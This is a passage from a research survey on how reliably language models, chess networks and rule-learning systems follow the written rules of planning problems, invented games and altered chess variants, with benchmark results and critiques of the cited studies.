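The best of three conventional planning programs solved 234. Some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. A model with a 1% chance of an inapplicable action at each step would complete a 200-step plan only 13% of the time, so the error rate on these problems must sometimes be very low. Many of the long plans probably repeat a simple pattern, though. A model that fails to solve a problem may also have found no plan, rather than broken a rule. The test never asks for all the applicable actions, the task on which earlier models did worst.

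Games in other formal languages have so far provided less direct evidence. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on arcade-style games defined in a video-game description language, but it measured how well the models played, not whether they could derive what the rules imply.

The models in the GDL study also had no way to run code. For planning problems, Huang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B write a program to enumerate the possibilities. Its score for listing applicable actions fell from 39.2% to 27.7%, mostly because the programs encoded the problems incorrectly or searched them badly. But across all eight kinds of question, the final answer was correct whenever the program's enumeration was correct. A stronger model might write such programs reliably. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* applies the same idea to games.

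## New games whose rules are stated in the prompt

The 35 games that Świechowski and colleagues used included chess and checkers, which language models have been trained on. When a game is invented for the test, there are no recorded games to imitate, so a model that keeps making legal moves without being given a list of them must be getting them from the rules in its prompt. Most of these tests state the rules in prose. Researchers also use invented games to test systems that write the rules out as code.

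### A strategy game from November 2026

*Legal Is Not Good* (Lucca, 2026) tested small models on hexfolk, a two-player strategy game written for the study. Players move units around an island of hexagonal tiles, capture villages and spend stars, the game's currency, on new units and technologies. A player wins by capturing the enemy capital or by having the higher score after 30 rounds. The game borrows ideas from The Battle of Polytopia and Catan, so a model's training data may cover the genre, but it cannot include these rules. Lucca pre-registered the study and recorded the questions and expected answers before the test games.

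In the free-text version, the model reads the rules and a description of the position, then writes one action. An illegal or unreadable action ends the turn, with no retry. Each model played 100 games against two simple programs and won none. Llama 3.1 8B gave invalid answers in 2,966 of 3,026 decisions (98.0%), and Ministral 3B in 2,983 of 3,032 (98.4%). Lucca had expected invalid answers in between 10 and 50% of decisions.

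The most common error is ordering a city to train a unit while another unit is standing on its tile, and this illegal move can have different causes. For example, if a player has 5 stars to spend and their only warrior is standing in the capital, and the model orders the capital to train a unit, the order is illegal until the warrior moves away.

In Lucca's pilot games, the prompt did not mention this rule, and 150 of the models' 239 illegal moves broke it. The simplest explanation is that the models did not know the rule. Lucca then added it to the prompt. In the test games, 75% of Llama's invalid answers and 43% of Ministral's still broke it, so the rule's absence from the prompt does not explain those errors. Bad syntax doesn't either, because the referee could tell what the model was trying to do. A deliberate violation is unlikely, since the move gains nothing and loses the model its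 turn. The prompt also describes the current position, so the model does not have to track it from earlier moves. Most likely, the model fails to apply the rule, which requires checking whether any unit is on the city's tile before giving the order. It could also have misread the position. Asking it what stands in the capital would help to show which of these happened.

The models probably made fewer different mistakes than the 98% figure suggests. They averaged about 30 decisions per game, or one per round, because nearly every answer was invalid and ended the turn. If the warrior never left the capital, the model faced almost the same choice in the next round. A harness that explained the error and allowed a retry might have produced a much lower rate.

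### Small models that can choose only legal moves

Lucca also ran a version in which the model gets a numbered list of legal actions and can answer only with one of the numbers. The invalid answers disappeared, but the models played worse than an opponent that chose legal actions at random. Both models also lost all 50 of their games against an opponent that followed a simple list of hand-written priorities.

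Two "decision models", which assign a probability to each option instead of writing text, played under similar conditions. The table gives results from 50 games against the random player. The last column shows how many actions each model took per turn before ending it, averaged over all its games.

| Model | Won | Lost | Drew | Actions per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 37 | 8 | 0.9 |
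| Ministral 3B | 1 | 47 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Gemini Decision | 40 | 9 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Nimble Decision | 50 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |

The random player took 2.8 actions per turn against the two language models, which often passed with units idle and stars unspent. Passing early cannot fully explain the results, because Qwen 2.5 7B acted about as often as the random player but won only 30% of its games against it and lost 40%.

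The option to end the turn always came last in the list, so Lucca repeated the test with two locally run models and a shuffled list. Their win rates did not change by more than chance could explain. But Llama strongly favored the first option, picking it in 62% of decisions, compared with the 22% expected from random choice. A model that picks by position can have a perfect record of legal play without using the rules.

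### Ludo with the legal moves withheld

Lucca's budget ruled out larger models, but *LUDOBENCH*, from April 2026, covers a wider range of sizes. Ludo is a familiar game, however, and its rules were almost certainly in the models' training data. The prompt states the rules, the position and the dice roll, but does not list the legal moves. The model answers with which of its four pieces to move. The benchmark has 40 positions for each type of situation. The table gives the percentage of all answers that were not legal moves, including any answers that were unreadable.

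| Situation | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen-Plus | DeepSeek-Chat | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll of six: bring out a piece or advance one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A piece blocks another of the same colour | 28 | 20 | 13 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A piece would overshoot the finish | 55 | 5 | 8 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| A piece can move along its home path | 65 | 8 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
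| Average of 11 situations | 39 | 10 | 8 | 4 | below 1 | below 1 |

A piece must land exactly on its final square. If that square is number 57 and the piece is on 55, a roll of 4 would take it to 59, so the player must move another piece. The prompt states this rule in two consecutive lines, but about 17 of Qwen-Plus's 18 illegal choices came in positions where the roll would take a piece past its final square. The model applied the other rules almost perfectly.

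Guessing a legal move is far easier in Ludo than in hexfolk, so the 39% error rate for Qwen 2.5 7B is not directly comparable to the 98% for models of similar size in hexfolk. In one sample Ludo position, the player has two pieces on the board and two in the base, and has rolled a five. Pieces can leave the base only on a six, so two of the four possible answers are legal, and a random guess would be illegal half the time. Qwen's error rate was between 50 and 68% in most situations that did not require a six, so it may hardly have used the rules there.

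Similarly, the perfect scores on sixes are weak evidence because a six lets pieces leave the base, which makes nearly every answer legal. *LUDOBENCH* attributes Qwen's success to the simplicity of the decision, but the number of legal answers may also explain it. A hexfolk player, by contrast, has to write out a complete action, and few of the actions it could write are legal.

The results for DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku are harder to dismiss. Both models made almost no illegal choices in any situation, even though this version of Ludo forbids two pieces of the same colour from sharing a square and many other versions allow it.

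### Games written by a language model

*Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* used OpenAI's o1 to write the games for its benchmark, gg-bench, because inventing games by hand is slow. The model wrote 1,000 rulebooks for two-player games, then a program for each game, including a function that returns the legal moves.

The researchers removed games whose programs crashed, ran too long or had too many possible actions. They then trained agents by self-play on the remaining games and kept only those in which one agent could beat another in more than 80% of matches, which showed that a better player could win. This left 126 games. In each one, the losing agent became the language models' opponent.

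Because o1 wrote both the rulebook and the program, the program might not match the rulebook. The researchers checked ten of the final games by hand and found that the programs followed the rules. But the filters favoured simpler rules. Combat games fell from 31% of the collection to 9%, while number games rose from 20% to 37%.

Generated games are not always new. In Isolation, players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13. They cannot claim a square next to one already claimed, and the game ends when a player cannot move. This is mathematically a version of Dawson's chess, a problem from the 1930s. When the researchers used GPT-4o to write the games instead, only ten of 1,000 passed the filters, and eight of those were close copies of tic-tac-toe.

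During play, the language model had a list of legal moves, and the harness asked it again if its answer was not on the list. Models without special reasoning training won 7 to 10% of their games, and reasoning models won 31 to 36%. Most of GPT-4o's failures were ordinary defeats, and only a small share came from invalid moves. Because the models had the list, these win rates mainly measure strategy.

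### What frontier models do with new rules

The largest test of recent models on new games, *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), also gives them a menu of legal actions along with the rulebook. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 generated card games with betting, hidden cards and unusual sequences of phases. If the harness could not extract a legal action from an answer, it played a random one. This happened in 0.33% of moves for the worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and never for seven others, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Llama 3.3 70B also had no such failures in 25,945 moves, but it finished last by a wide margin.

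The quality of play is further evidence of whether the models used the rules. For 27 of the games, the researchers computed an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In the solved games that the researchers could score, GPT-6 Astra chose an action as good as the best available one in 99% of decisions. The weakest models did so in 89% of decisions in the easiest games and 69% in the hardest. The models had no recorded games to copy, so GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect play across such varied games is strong evidence that it worked out the consequences of the written rules.

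An audit found that 34 of the 50 rulebooks omitted or misstated some detail, such as whether a prize card was random. Replaying games with corrected rulebooks changed no model's rank by more than one place.

*Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models without giving them a list of legal moves. The player draws a path across a grid and submits it, and the game accepts only paths that satisfy every rule. Normally the player has to discover the rules. In one experiment, the researchers put the true rules in the prompt and, for comparison, tried general advice of the same length. The scores run from 0 to 100 and reward solving levels in few actions. Each model played the first five levels of eight games, five times each.

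| Model | No extra text | General advice | True rules | Runs completed with true rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 6 of 40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained on other puzzles | 15.9 | 20.2 | 47.7 | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 | 40 of 40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 68.8 | 98.6 | 40 of 40 |

When given the rules, the two frontier models solved every level. This is the best evidence here that current models can follow unfamiliar written rules without a list of legal answers, but it does not show how often they made illegal moves. The scoring compares the model with people who had to discover the rules as they played, so a model could submit a few invalid paths and still score close to 100. These early levels also use small grids, and half of the games combine rules from the published video game The Witness.

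The base version of Qwen gained almost nothing from the same rules. After training on 22 other puzzle games, it gained much more from them, even though its training had never included written rules. The trained version returned no plan in 57% of its calls, often because it had used up its text limit working through the rules, so it might have done even better with a higher limit. All the models in this experiment ran with their reasoning mode switched off.

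Some 2026 models still give invalid answers. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tested models on familiar rules, using the old game of xiangqi (Chinese chess). With the board visible, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 lost none of their 357 games through an invalid or missing move, but Qwen 3.7 Max lost 25.5% of its games that way. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) tested two small models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the games rejected 81% of their moves in free play.

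### Stating a rule and applying it every turn

A model with the rules in its prompt can state any of them by copying the text. Stating a rule correctly shows that the model can find it, but not that it will check the rule before each move.

Rules in an agent's own notes can go unused too. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes a chess agent based on GPT-5.5 that learned from its defeats by writing notes and code. Its notes and code checks forbade an early knight capture that loses the knight, but the agent kept making the capture because it took moves from its opening book, a fixed list of prepared moves, before the checks ran. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026), an agent that had to trap a cat noted that walls should seal the gateways shared by several escape routes. It didn't place its walls that way, and the cat reached the edge of the board by step 11. Both cases concern advice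 about good play, which is harder to apply than most legality rules, but a written legality rule can go unused in the same way.

A rule can also drop out of the model's input partway through a game. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) examined 109 failed attempts at levels of unfamiliar games and attributed six mainly to the harness, which had cut the history containing rules the model had already learned. In other cases, the model seems to ignore the result of its own move. In a coloured-water sorting puzzle described in *AI GameStore* (2026), GPT-5.2 repeatedly tried to pour from one tube into another when the game did not allow it.

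A model could answer every question about the rulebook correctly and still break a rule in most of its games, because a small chance of error on each move adds up over a game. To measure both knowledge of the rules and compliance with them, an experimenter could withhold the list of legal moves and, after each illegal move, ask the model which rule applies and whether the position satisfies it.

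## Changed rules and unfamiliar positions

An invented game keeps a player from relying on remembered moves, but it also changes everything else about the task. A more controlled test changes one thing about a game the player already knows.

Researchers can test whether a player applies the rules or imitates examples by keeping the rules the same and giving it unfamiliar positions, where it has no close examples to imitate. A bishop moves the same way on every board, so a player that applies the rules should still make few illegal moves. Researchers can also keep the familiar board and change a rule, so that some common moves the player has learned from examples become illegal.

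Rewording a game's rules neither changes them nor makes the positions unfamiliar. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe by numbering the squares so that every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. Over 100 games per version, language models played the disguised games about as well as the original. Their written reasoning showed that they often recognised the game, so they could still have used remembered positions.

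### Familiar, near and far chess positions

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* sorts positions by how likely a language model is to have met them in training. Companies do not publish their training data, so the researchers used a database of 2.7 million games between strong players as a guide. They built three classes of 500 positions:

- Familiar positions come from well-known openings, and each occurs in at least 1,000 games in the database.
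- Near positions arise after ten random legal moves by each side and do not occur in the database.
- Far positions have the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. The researchers discarded impossible boards and finished games.

The prompt contained a FEN line and a request for the best move in both SAN and UCI notation. The table shows the percentage of answers that were not legal moves, including unreadable ones. It uses the UCI answers for the GPT models and the SAN answers for the other two. All models ran at their lowest reasoning setting unless marked otherwise in the table.

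| Model | Familiar | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0 | 0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |

In SAN, all three GPT models at their lowest setting gave illegal answers in at least 70% of far positions. On average, their share of legal moves was 4.72 times as high in familiar positions as in far ones, and 1.46 times as high as in near ones. GPT-3.5 raises the first average, because its legal share in the UCI answers was 8.9 times as high in familiar positions as in far ones, compared with 2.6 times for GPT-4o and 2.8 for GPT-5.

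Claude's result for far positions partly reflects a formatting failure. In 200 of the 500 positions, it began reasoning at length despite an instruction to return only a short structured answer, and reached the length limit. In the other 300, 54.3% of its answers were illegal.

On far boards, reasoning reduced illegal moves much more than switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 did. Switching models lowered the share of illegal moves by less than three percentage points, while moderate reasoning lowered GPT-5's share from 65.0% to 12.4%. GPT-5 also used more tokens on far boards, about 17,000 per position compared with 3,400 on familiar ones.

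The researchers suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, because each 1,000 tokens improved move quality by 22.5% in familiar positions but only 3.8% in positions far from those. This is weak evidence about rule-following. A player that worked out every move from the rules would also need more steps when it had no remembered move to start from, so its gain per token would fall too. When GPT-5 answered in UCI notation, reasoning prevented about four-fifths of its illegal moves in these unfamiliar positions.

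### Strange boards or boards in check

The far boards are harder as well as unfamiliar, because the player is in check in more than half of them, compared with 0.4% of the familiar positions.

On far boards, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning gave illegal answers in 21.9% of the positions in check. In the other far positions, the lowest rate of any model was 0.9%, or about two errors in 230. This rate must also be from GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, since no other model made few enough errors overall. So with reasoning, nearly all of its remaining errors came from positions in check.

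Unfamiliarity did affect models that answered with little or no reasoning. In positions without check, GPT-4o's share of illegal moves rose from 32.7% on near boards to 51.7% on far ones. A stricter experiment would match the classes of board for check and the number of legal moves, though the researchers argue that unfamiliar boards inevitably differ in structure from familiar ones.

The paper also argues that people who know the rules would slow down on a strange board but would not break the rules more often. In an experiment it cites, novices and experts looked for checks in an unfamiliar notation and made errors less than 1% of the time. That task is much simpler than choosing a legal move on a crowded random board, and nobody has tested people on these 500 positions.

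### Rotated and mirrored boards

A model also has to read the FEN line correctly. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* by rotating boards 180 degrees. Without pawns or castling, the rotation should not change the position's value to either player, because the remaining pieces move the same way in every direction.

Six language models from 2025 evaluated 500 such pairs. Hu and colleagues called a pair consistent if the two evaluations differed by at most the value of three pawns. No model was consistent on more than 10.6% of the pairs. Swapping left and right was much less disruptive. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek Chat and Kimi K2 Turbo were consistent on 71 to 76% of mirrored pairs.

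The models had instructions to reject illegal positions, but they rejected many legal ones. In 1,324 of 3,000 answers about rotated boards, they wrongly called the position illegal or impossible. In 818 of these, they said there was an extra king, although each side had exactly one. Refusals of any kind rose from 355 on the original boards to 1,367 on the same boards after rotation.

The models evidently applied the rule that a side may have only one king but misread where the pieces stood. FEN lists the board from Black's home rank to White's, and the rotation usually puts the white king where a black king normally appears. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models depend on the usual order of the symbols.

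The positions were odd even before rotation because the researchers had played random moves and then removed the pawns. Nearly half of the original positions also had castling rights that the rotated ones lacked. Neither fact explains why a model would count two white kings. However, five of the six models answered without extended reasoning, so the test does not show whether more careful reading would solve the problem.

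Hu and colleagues also gave the models 500 illegal positions. The share they rejected ranged from 44.2% for DeepSeek Chat to 96.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model that reasoned before answering. These rates need to be read alongside results for legal positions, since a model that rejected every position would score 100%.

### Chess networks on shuffled boards

Specialised chess networks handle unfamiliar positions better. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on about 528 million positions, each labelled with the move chosen by the engine Stockfish. They first removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. The network received each position as a FEN string, and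 no mask blocked illegal moves.

| Boards | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.45% |
| Two to four white rooks and 3 to 15 white knights | 90.2% |

Chess960, also called Fischer random chess, shuffles the pieces on each player's home rank. The ordinary rules apply, apart from details of castling. The network's first move was illegal in about 34 of the 959 unfamiliar starting positions.

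On the boards with many knights and rooks, Black has only a king, so White cannot be in check or have a pinned piece. The network's errors must have other causes, such as moving a piece in the wrong way or onto a square that another white piece occupies. Most errors on the far boards in the language-model study involved check, so the two sets of boards test different parts of the rules.

Mészáros and colleagues then had the network play whole games. Its moves were legal 99.92% of the time in ordinary chess and 99.36% in Chess960. Stockfish played the first ten moves for each side in the Chess960 games, so the 99.36% figure leaves out the opening, where the shuffled pieces matter most.

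In a third game, Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. The network's moves were legal 95.96% of the time. If errors were independent, the network would make 40 moves without an illegal one 97%, 77% and 19% of the time in the three games. A network can transfer most of what it learned about legal moves to an unfamiliar game and still break a rule in most games it plays.

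Its playing strength fell too. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it finished third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. In Horde it came last, behind five versions of a related engine that supports the variant. Strength can also fall when every move is legal. A smaller network described in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* had a rating of 2054 in ordinary online blitz games but 1539 in Chess960 against other programs. A move generator supplied its legal moves, so the drop reflects only how well it chose among them.

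### Brittle legality in chess-trained language models

Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained three copies of a 25-million-parameter network to predict the best move in a position, then tested them on 600 positions from new checkmate puzzles. The copy trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions gave legal moves 98.5% of the time. The copy trained on 54,681 positions from games that Stockfish played against itself did so 28.3% of the time, and the copy trained on both sets did so 99.5% of the time.

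Tang concludes that whether such a network plays legally depends largely on the kind of position it trains on. The comparison cannot show this, because the puzzle set was also 244 times as large as the set of game positions, and the network trained on puzzles for 20 times as long. Toshniwal and colleagues found that networks trained on small sets of ordinary games also play many illegal moves. A fair test would use equal numbers of puzzle and game positions.

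A small change to the prompt gives clearer evidence of brittleness. Tang told some models how many moves they needed to force checkmate, which does not affect what moves are legal. The share of legal moves rose from 5.5% to 20.0% for OpenLLaMA, a general model with three billion parameters. It fell from 19.3% to 3.1% for RedPajama, a model of similar size, and from 76.3% to 66.3% for ChessGPT-Chat, a version of RedPajama trained further on chess text and games.

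Tang also used a checking program to reject bad answers. RedPajama found at least one legal move in 50.8% of positions with ten attempts and no feedback, and in 95.3% with feedback. But the feedback listed the legal moves, so much of the gain may come from copying a move from the list.

### Knights and bishops exchanged

In the best-known early test of changed conditions, *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave language models the first four moves of a chess game and asked whether the moves were legal. In the altered version, the knights and bishops swapped starting squares. White can normally open with Nf3 because a knight starts on g1. After the swap, that knight starts on f1, from which it can reach e3 or g3 but not f3.

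Half of the 400 openings were legal, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, scored 87.8% with the usual set-up and 53.6% when the knights and bishops started on different squares. It answered correctly every time it was asked where these pieces now started, but it could not use that information to judge the moves.

The exchange does not change how each piece moves, so it tests unfamiliar positions as well as changed rules. Wu and colleagues also changed a rule of the card game SET. Three cards normally form a set if, for each of four attributes, the cards are all the same or all different. Under the altered rule, exactly two of the three had to show the same number of symbols. GPT-4 received two cards and had to find the third on a board of twelve. Its score fell from 100% to 61%, although it correctly judged whether three given cards formed a set under the new rule 96%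 of the time.

Part of that fall may be because the altered rule makes the task harder. Under the normal rule, two cards determine the third, so the player can work it out and then look for it. Under the altered rule, the third card could have either of two numbers, so the player has to check which of the two possible cards is on the board.

Wu and colleagues found that examples narrowed a similar gap in arithmetic. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers in base 9 correctly 38.6% of the time without examples and 88.4% of the time with sixteen worked examples. In base 10, also with sixteen examples, it was correct 99.9% of the time. Stating a new rule may therefore be less effective than stating it with examples.

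These results are from 2023, and later models handle changed rules much better. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed exchanged symbols almost perfectly in short programs, but not in long ones, and GPT-6 Astra solved every puzzle level in *Witness* when the prompt stated the rules. In one set of tests by Świechowski and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave exactly correct answers 95% of the time for checkers and 90% for a version with compulsory captures. With about 20 cases per game, that difference is a single case. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 25% to 5%. The models received the complete rules of each version, which is easier than combining a remembered game with one stated exception.

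### Where the old and new rules disagree

The usual illegal-move rate is a poor measure of compliance with a changed rule, because most moves are legal under both the old and new rules. Suppose a prompt forbids castling, but a model still tries to castle once in every game of 40 moves. Its illegal-move rate is only 2.5%, even though it breaks the new rule in every game.

An experimenter should test positions in which the old and new rules allow different moves, and compare the model's choices with and without the change. Suppose the new rules of a chess game ban castling. If the model castles in 60 of 100 positions under the ordinary rules and in six of them under the ban, the ban has reduced castling by 90%. The comparison is needed because a model that seldom castles anyway would produce few violations even if the ban had no effect on its choices.

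A rule that permits new moves needs a different test, because ignoring it doesn't lead a player to make illegal moves. If a variant lets pawns move sideways, a player's failure to apply the rule would show only when it was asked to list all the legal moves or reached a position in which the sideways move was clearly best.

### What one changed rule costs

If a program computes its moves from a formal description, its designer can change a rule by editing that description, as with the single condition that closed a corner in tic-tac-toe. The program follows the new rule immediately, but the designer still has to check for side effects.

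AlphaZero gets the rules of a game from a simulator, so a rule change is made there. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) explored alternative rules for chess, including a version without castling, by training AlphaZero from scratch on each variant. Because the simulator supplies the legal moves, training improves only the quality of play.

A network trained on ordinary chess would still play legally if it were put into the new simulator without retraining. It might play badly, because it would evaluate positions as if they came from the old game. It might also give a newly permitted move such a low prior probability that the search would hardly ever try it. MuZero would have a further problem, because its search would still predict positions with a model of the old game.

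A sequence network has no simulator and no place in its input for a rule, so someone has to produce records of the new game and train the network on them, though not necessarily from scratch. Marosi and Antal's chess networks learned the withheld rule about check with a small fraction of the training that a new network needed. The saving may be smaller for a rule that contradicts what a network has learned, because those networks had only lacked examples of the check rule.

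| Player | What has to change | When it obeys the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Program with a formal description | A line of the description | Immediately |
| AlphaZero | The simulator, then the network's training | Immediately, but it plays well only after training |
| Sequence network | The game records and the network's training | After training, with some errors |
| Language model | A sentence in the prompt | Immediately, if it applies the sentence |

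A language model may also have to infer a rule change from examples, which is harder than reading about it. In *SciGame* (2026), nine models tried to work out scientific laws from four observations. They succeeded 58.6% of the time with the original historical laws and never with altered versions. Familiar laws may have misled them, but four observations were often too few to determine an altered law, so the failures can't all be attributed to familiarity.

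Stating the new rule in the prompt is by far the easiest of these changes, and the only one where compliance depends on how the player interprets the rule. A harness can check each move, but its code then needs the new rule too. Otherwise, it will reject moves that the new rule permits and accept moves that the rule forbids.

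## Systems that turn play records and prose into explicit rules

Some systems start from play records or prose and write out explicit rules in logic or ordinary code. A program then computes the legal moves from those rules, as a GDL player does, so the moves are only as reliable as the rules the system has written. By contrast, a sequence network keeps what it has learned about the rules in its weights, where it is hard to read or edit, and a language model with a rulebook in its prompt has to apply the rules afresh at every move.

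### Learning logical rules from play

In general game playing, a program receives the rules of a game and has to play it. Cropper, Evans and Law (2019) reversed the task in *Inductive general game playing*. They took 50 games from the general game playing competition, including checkers, Sudoku and Sokoban, and recorded 1,000 plays of each, using random legal moves and at most 100 steps per play. Learning programs then had to recover the rules for four keywords in the Game Description Language (GDL): legal, next, goal and terminal.

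These records, unlike the ones the chess networks learned from, list every legal move in every position, so the learner can treat all other moves as illegal. It could not draw that conclusion from a record of only the moves played, because most of the moves a player doesn't choose are legal.

Cropper and colleagues illustrate the task with a one-player version of Fizz Buzz. The player counts upwards but should say "fizz" for multiples of three, "buzz" for multiples of five and "fizzbuzz" for multiples of both. Suppose the count stands at 9 and the player has given six correct answers so far. The record lists four legal moves: saying 9, fizz, buzz or fizzbuzz. Saying any other number from 0 to 31 is illegal. A learner might consider three rules for the numbers:

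- The player may always say 9. This fits the position, but at the next step, with the count at 10, the record no longer lists 9 as legal, so the rule fails.
- The player may say any number greater than the number of correct answers. This permits 9, but it also permits 7 and 8, which the record excludes.
- The player may say the current count. This fits both positions.

The three words are legal in every position, so the learner can add them as unconditional facts:

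```
legal(player, say(N)) :- true(count(N)).
legal(player, say(fizz)).
legal(player, say(buzz)).
legal(player, say(fizzbuzz)).
```

In fizz buzz, saying 9 is legal but wrong, because the correct answer is "fizz". Only the rules for the next state and the score depend on whether an answer is correct, and they are much harder to learn than the other rules. The records include no fact meaning "correct answer", so the learner has to invent that concept or repeat its definition wherever it needs it. The reference rules for the score in Connect Four contain 72 conditions and use helper concepts such as "line", without which they would need more than 400 conditions.

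Cropper and colleagues tested four systems for inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that searches for logical rules consistent with examples. They also tried a nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar recorded positions and copies their answers. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on true facts and accuracy on false ones. A task is one of the four keywords in one game.

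| Method | Balanced accuracy | Tasks solved without error |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every fact | 48% | 4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 80% | 19% |
| ASPAL | 55% | 10% |
| Aleph | 66% | 18% |
| Metagol | 69% | 34% |
| ILASP | 86% | 40% |

Metagol was less accurate than the nearest-neighbour method on average but solved nearly twice as many tasks perfectly. A system that finds the right rule gets every position right, while one that copies similar positions is often nearly right. Only the perfectly solved tasks are much use for a move generator. A playable game also needs all four sets of rules, so ILASP learned at most 40% of the games completely, and probably far fewer. The researchers mostly used general settings and warn against ranking the four systems by these scores.

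Some rules may never come into effect in random play. In *Inducing game rules from varying quality game play*, Flynn (2020) therefore trained Metagol, Aleph and ILASP on records of random games, on games played by Sancho, the program that won the 2014 general game playing competition, and on mixtures of the two. Flynn then tested the learned rules on both kinds of play. Some games were easier to learn from one kind of record than from the other, but no overall trend was statistically significant. Adding more games did not reliably help either.

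Records of skilled play can also leave out rules. In the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect, Flynn observed that Sancho always defected. Records of its games would therefore show that cooperating is legal, but not how many points it earns. The tests can also miss errors in the learned rules because they use only a sample of positions. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, too many to compare the learned rules with the true ones in every position. If a rule takes effect in neither the training games nor the test games, a learner can miss it and still get a perfect score.

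### Language models and hidden rules

A language model can also propose rules in plain English from examples. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, using chess-like games on boards 8 to 15 squares wide. Each game had four types of piece that moved in familiar ways, such as any distance along a diagonal, and four that followed special rules, such as moving any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. The models saw a short transcript of legal moves and had to state how each piece moves. There were 225 transcripts, one for each way of choosing four of six familiar rules and four of six special rules.

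Most models identified the familiar rules more than 90% of the time. On one of the special rules, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55 to 65% of the time, but the models trained to reason at length were right less than 25% of the time. The reasoning models also did worse on special rules in the other three games, based on poker, dice and blackjack.

This is surprising, because reasoning greatly reduced illegal moves when GPT-5 played on random chess boards. In that test, however, the model already knew the rules and only had to apply them. To explain their result, Jin and colleagues treat reasoning as a series of small corrections to a belief. If y is the right answer and mₖ is the belief after step k, then

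mₖ = mₖ₋₁ + γ[α(y − mₖ₋₁) + ε].

Here γ is the step size, α measures how relevant the question at that step is, and ε is random error in answering it. The formula suggests that a model can fail in three ways: it can ask a misleading question, which makes α negative and pushes the belief away from the answer; it can answer a good question wrongly; or it can stop too early or too late. The paper argues that the expected error first falls and then rises as the reasoning gets longer, so there is a best length.

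The formula doesn't produce that curve if all the steps are alike. With γ = 0.2, α = 1 and a random error of variance 1, each step multiplies the expected squared error by 0.64 and adds 0.04. Starting from 1, the error falls to 0.68, then 0.48, and levels off at about 0.11 without ever rising. Longer reasoning can hurt only if later steps are worse than earlier ones, for example because the questions become less relevant. That may well happen in practice, but it needs separate evidence.

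The experiment has other weaknesses. Three of the four reasoning models, all except OpenAI's o3, were small. Two had 32 billion parameters and one was sold as a "mini" version, so size may explain part of the gap. GPT-4o judged whether each stated rule matched the true one, although it was also one of the models tested. A few moves per piece may fit several rules, and a model would lose credit for naming a different rule that was consistent with every move. Running each proposed rule as a program would at least have shown whether it fitted the transcript.

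### Writing a game as a Python program

*Code World Models for General Game Playing*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, describes a system that does run its proposed rules. A code world model is a program, written by a language model, that implements a game's legal moves, transitions and endings. The system gets the rules in prose as well as examples of play, so it has much less to guess than the logic learners did. It works in five steps:

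1. The agent plays five complete games at random. It records each position, the legal moves, the move made and the rewards.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the rulebook, the recorded games and a list of the functions to write. It then writes a Python program with functions that list the legal moves, apply a move, and return the next player and the rewards.
3. The system turns each recorded transition into unit tests, which are small automatic checks that the program gives the recorded result.
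4. If a test fails, the language model receives the program and the error message and writes a corrected version. The system keeps many versions and usually chooses to repair one that passes most tests or has had few repairs. It stops when a version passes every test or after 500 attempts.
5. To choose a move in a real game, the agent runs 1,000 simulations inside the program, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The language model no longer chooses any moves.

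In the tic-tac-toe position used earlier, X holds 1 and 5 and O holds 2 and 3. A test for this position would check that the legal moves are 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9. If X then marked 9 in the recorded game, another test would check that the game is over and X has won. A program that checked only rows and columns would fail the second test, and the error message would show how the actual result differed from the expected one.

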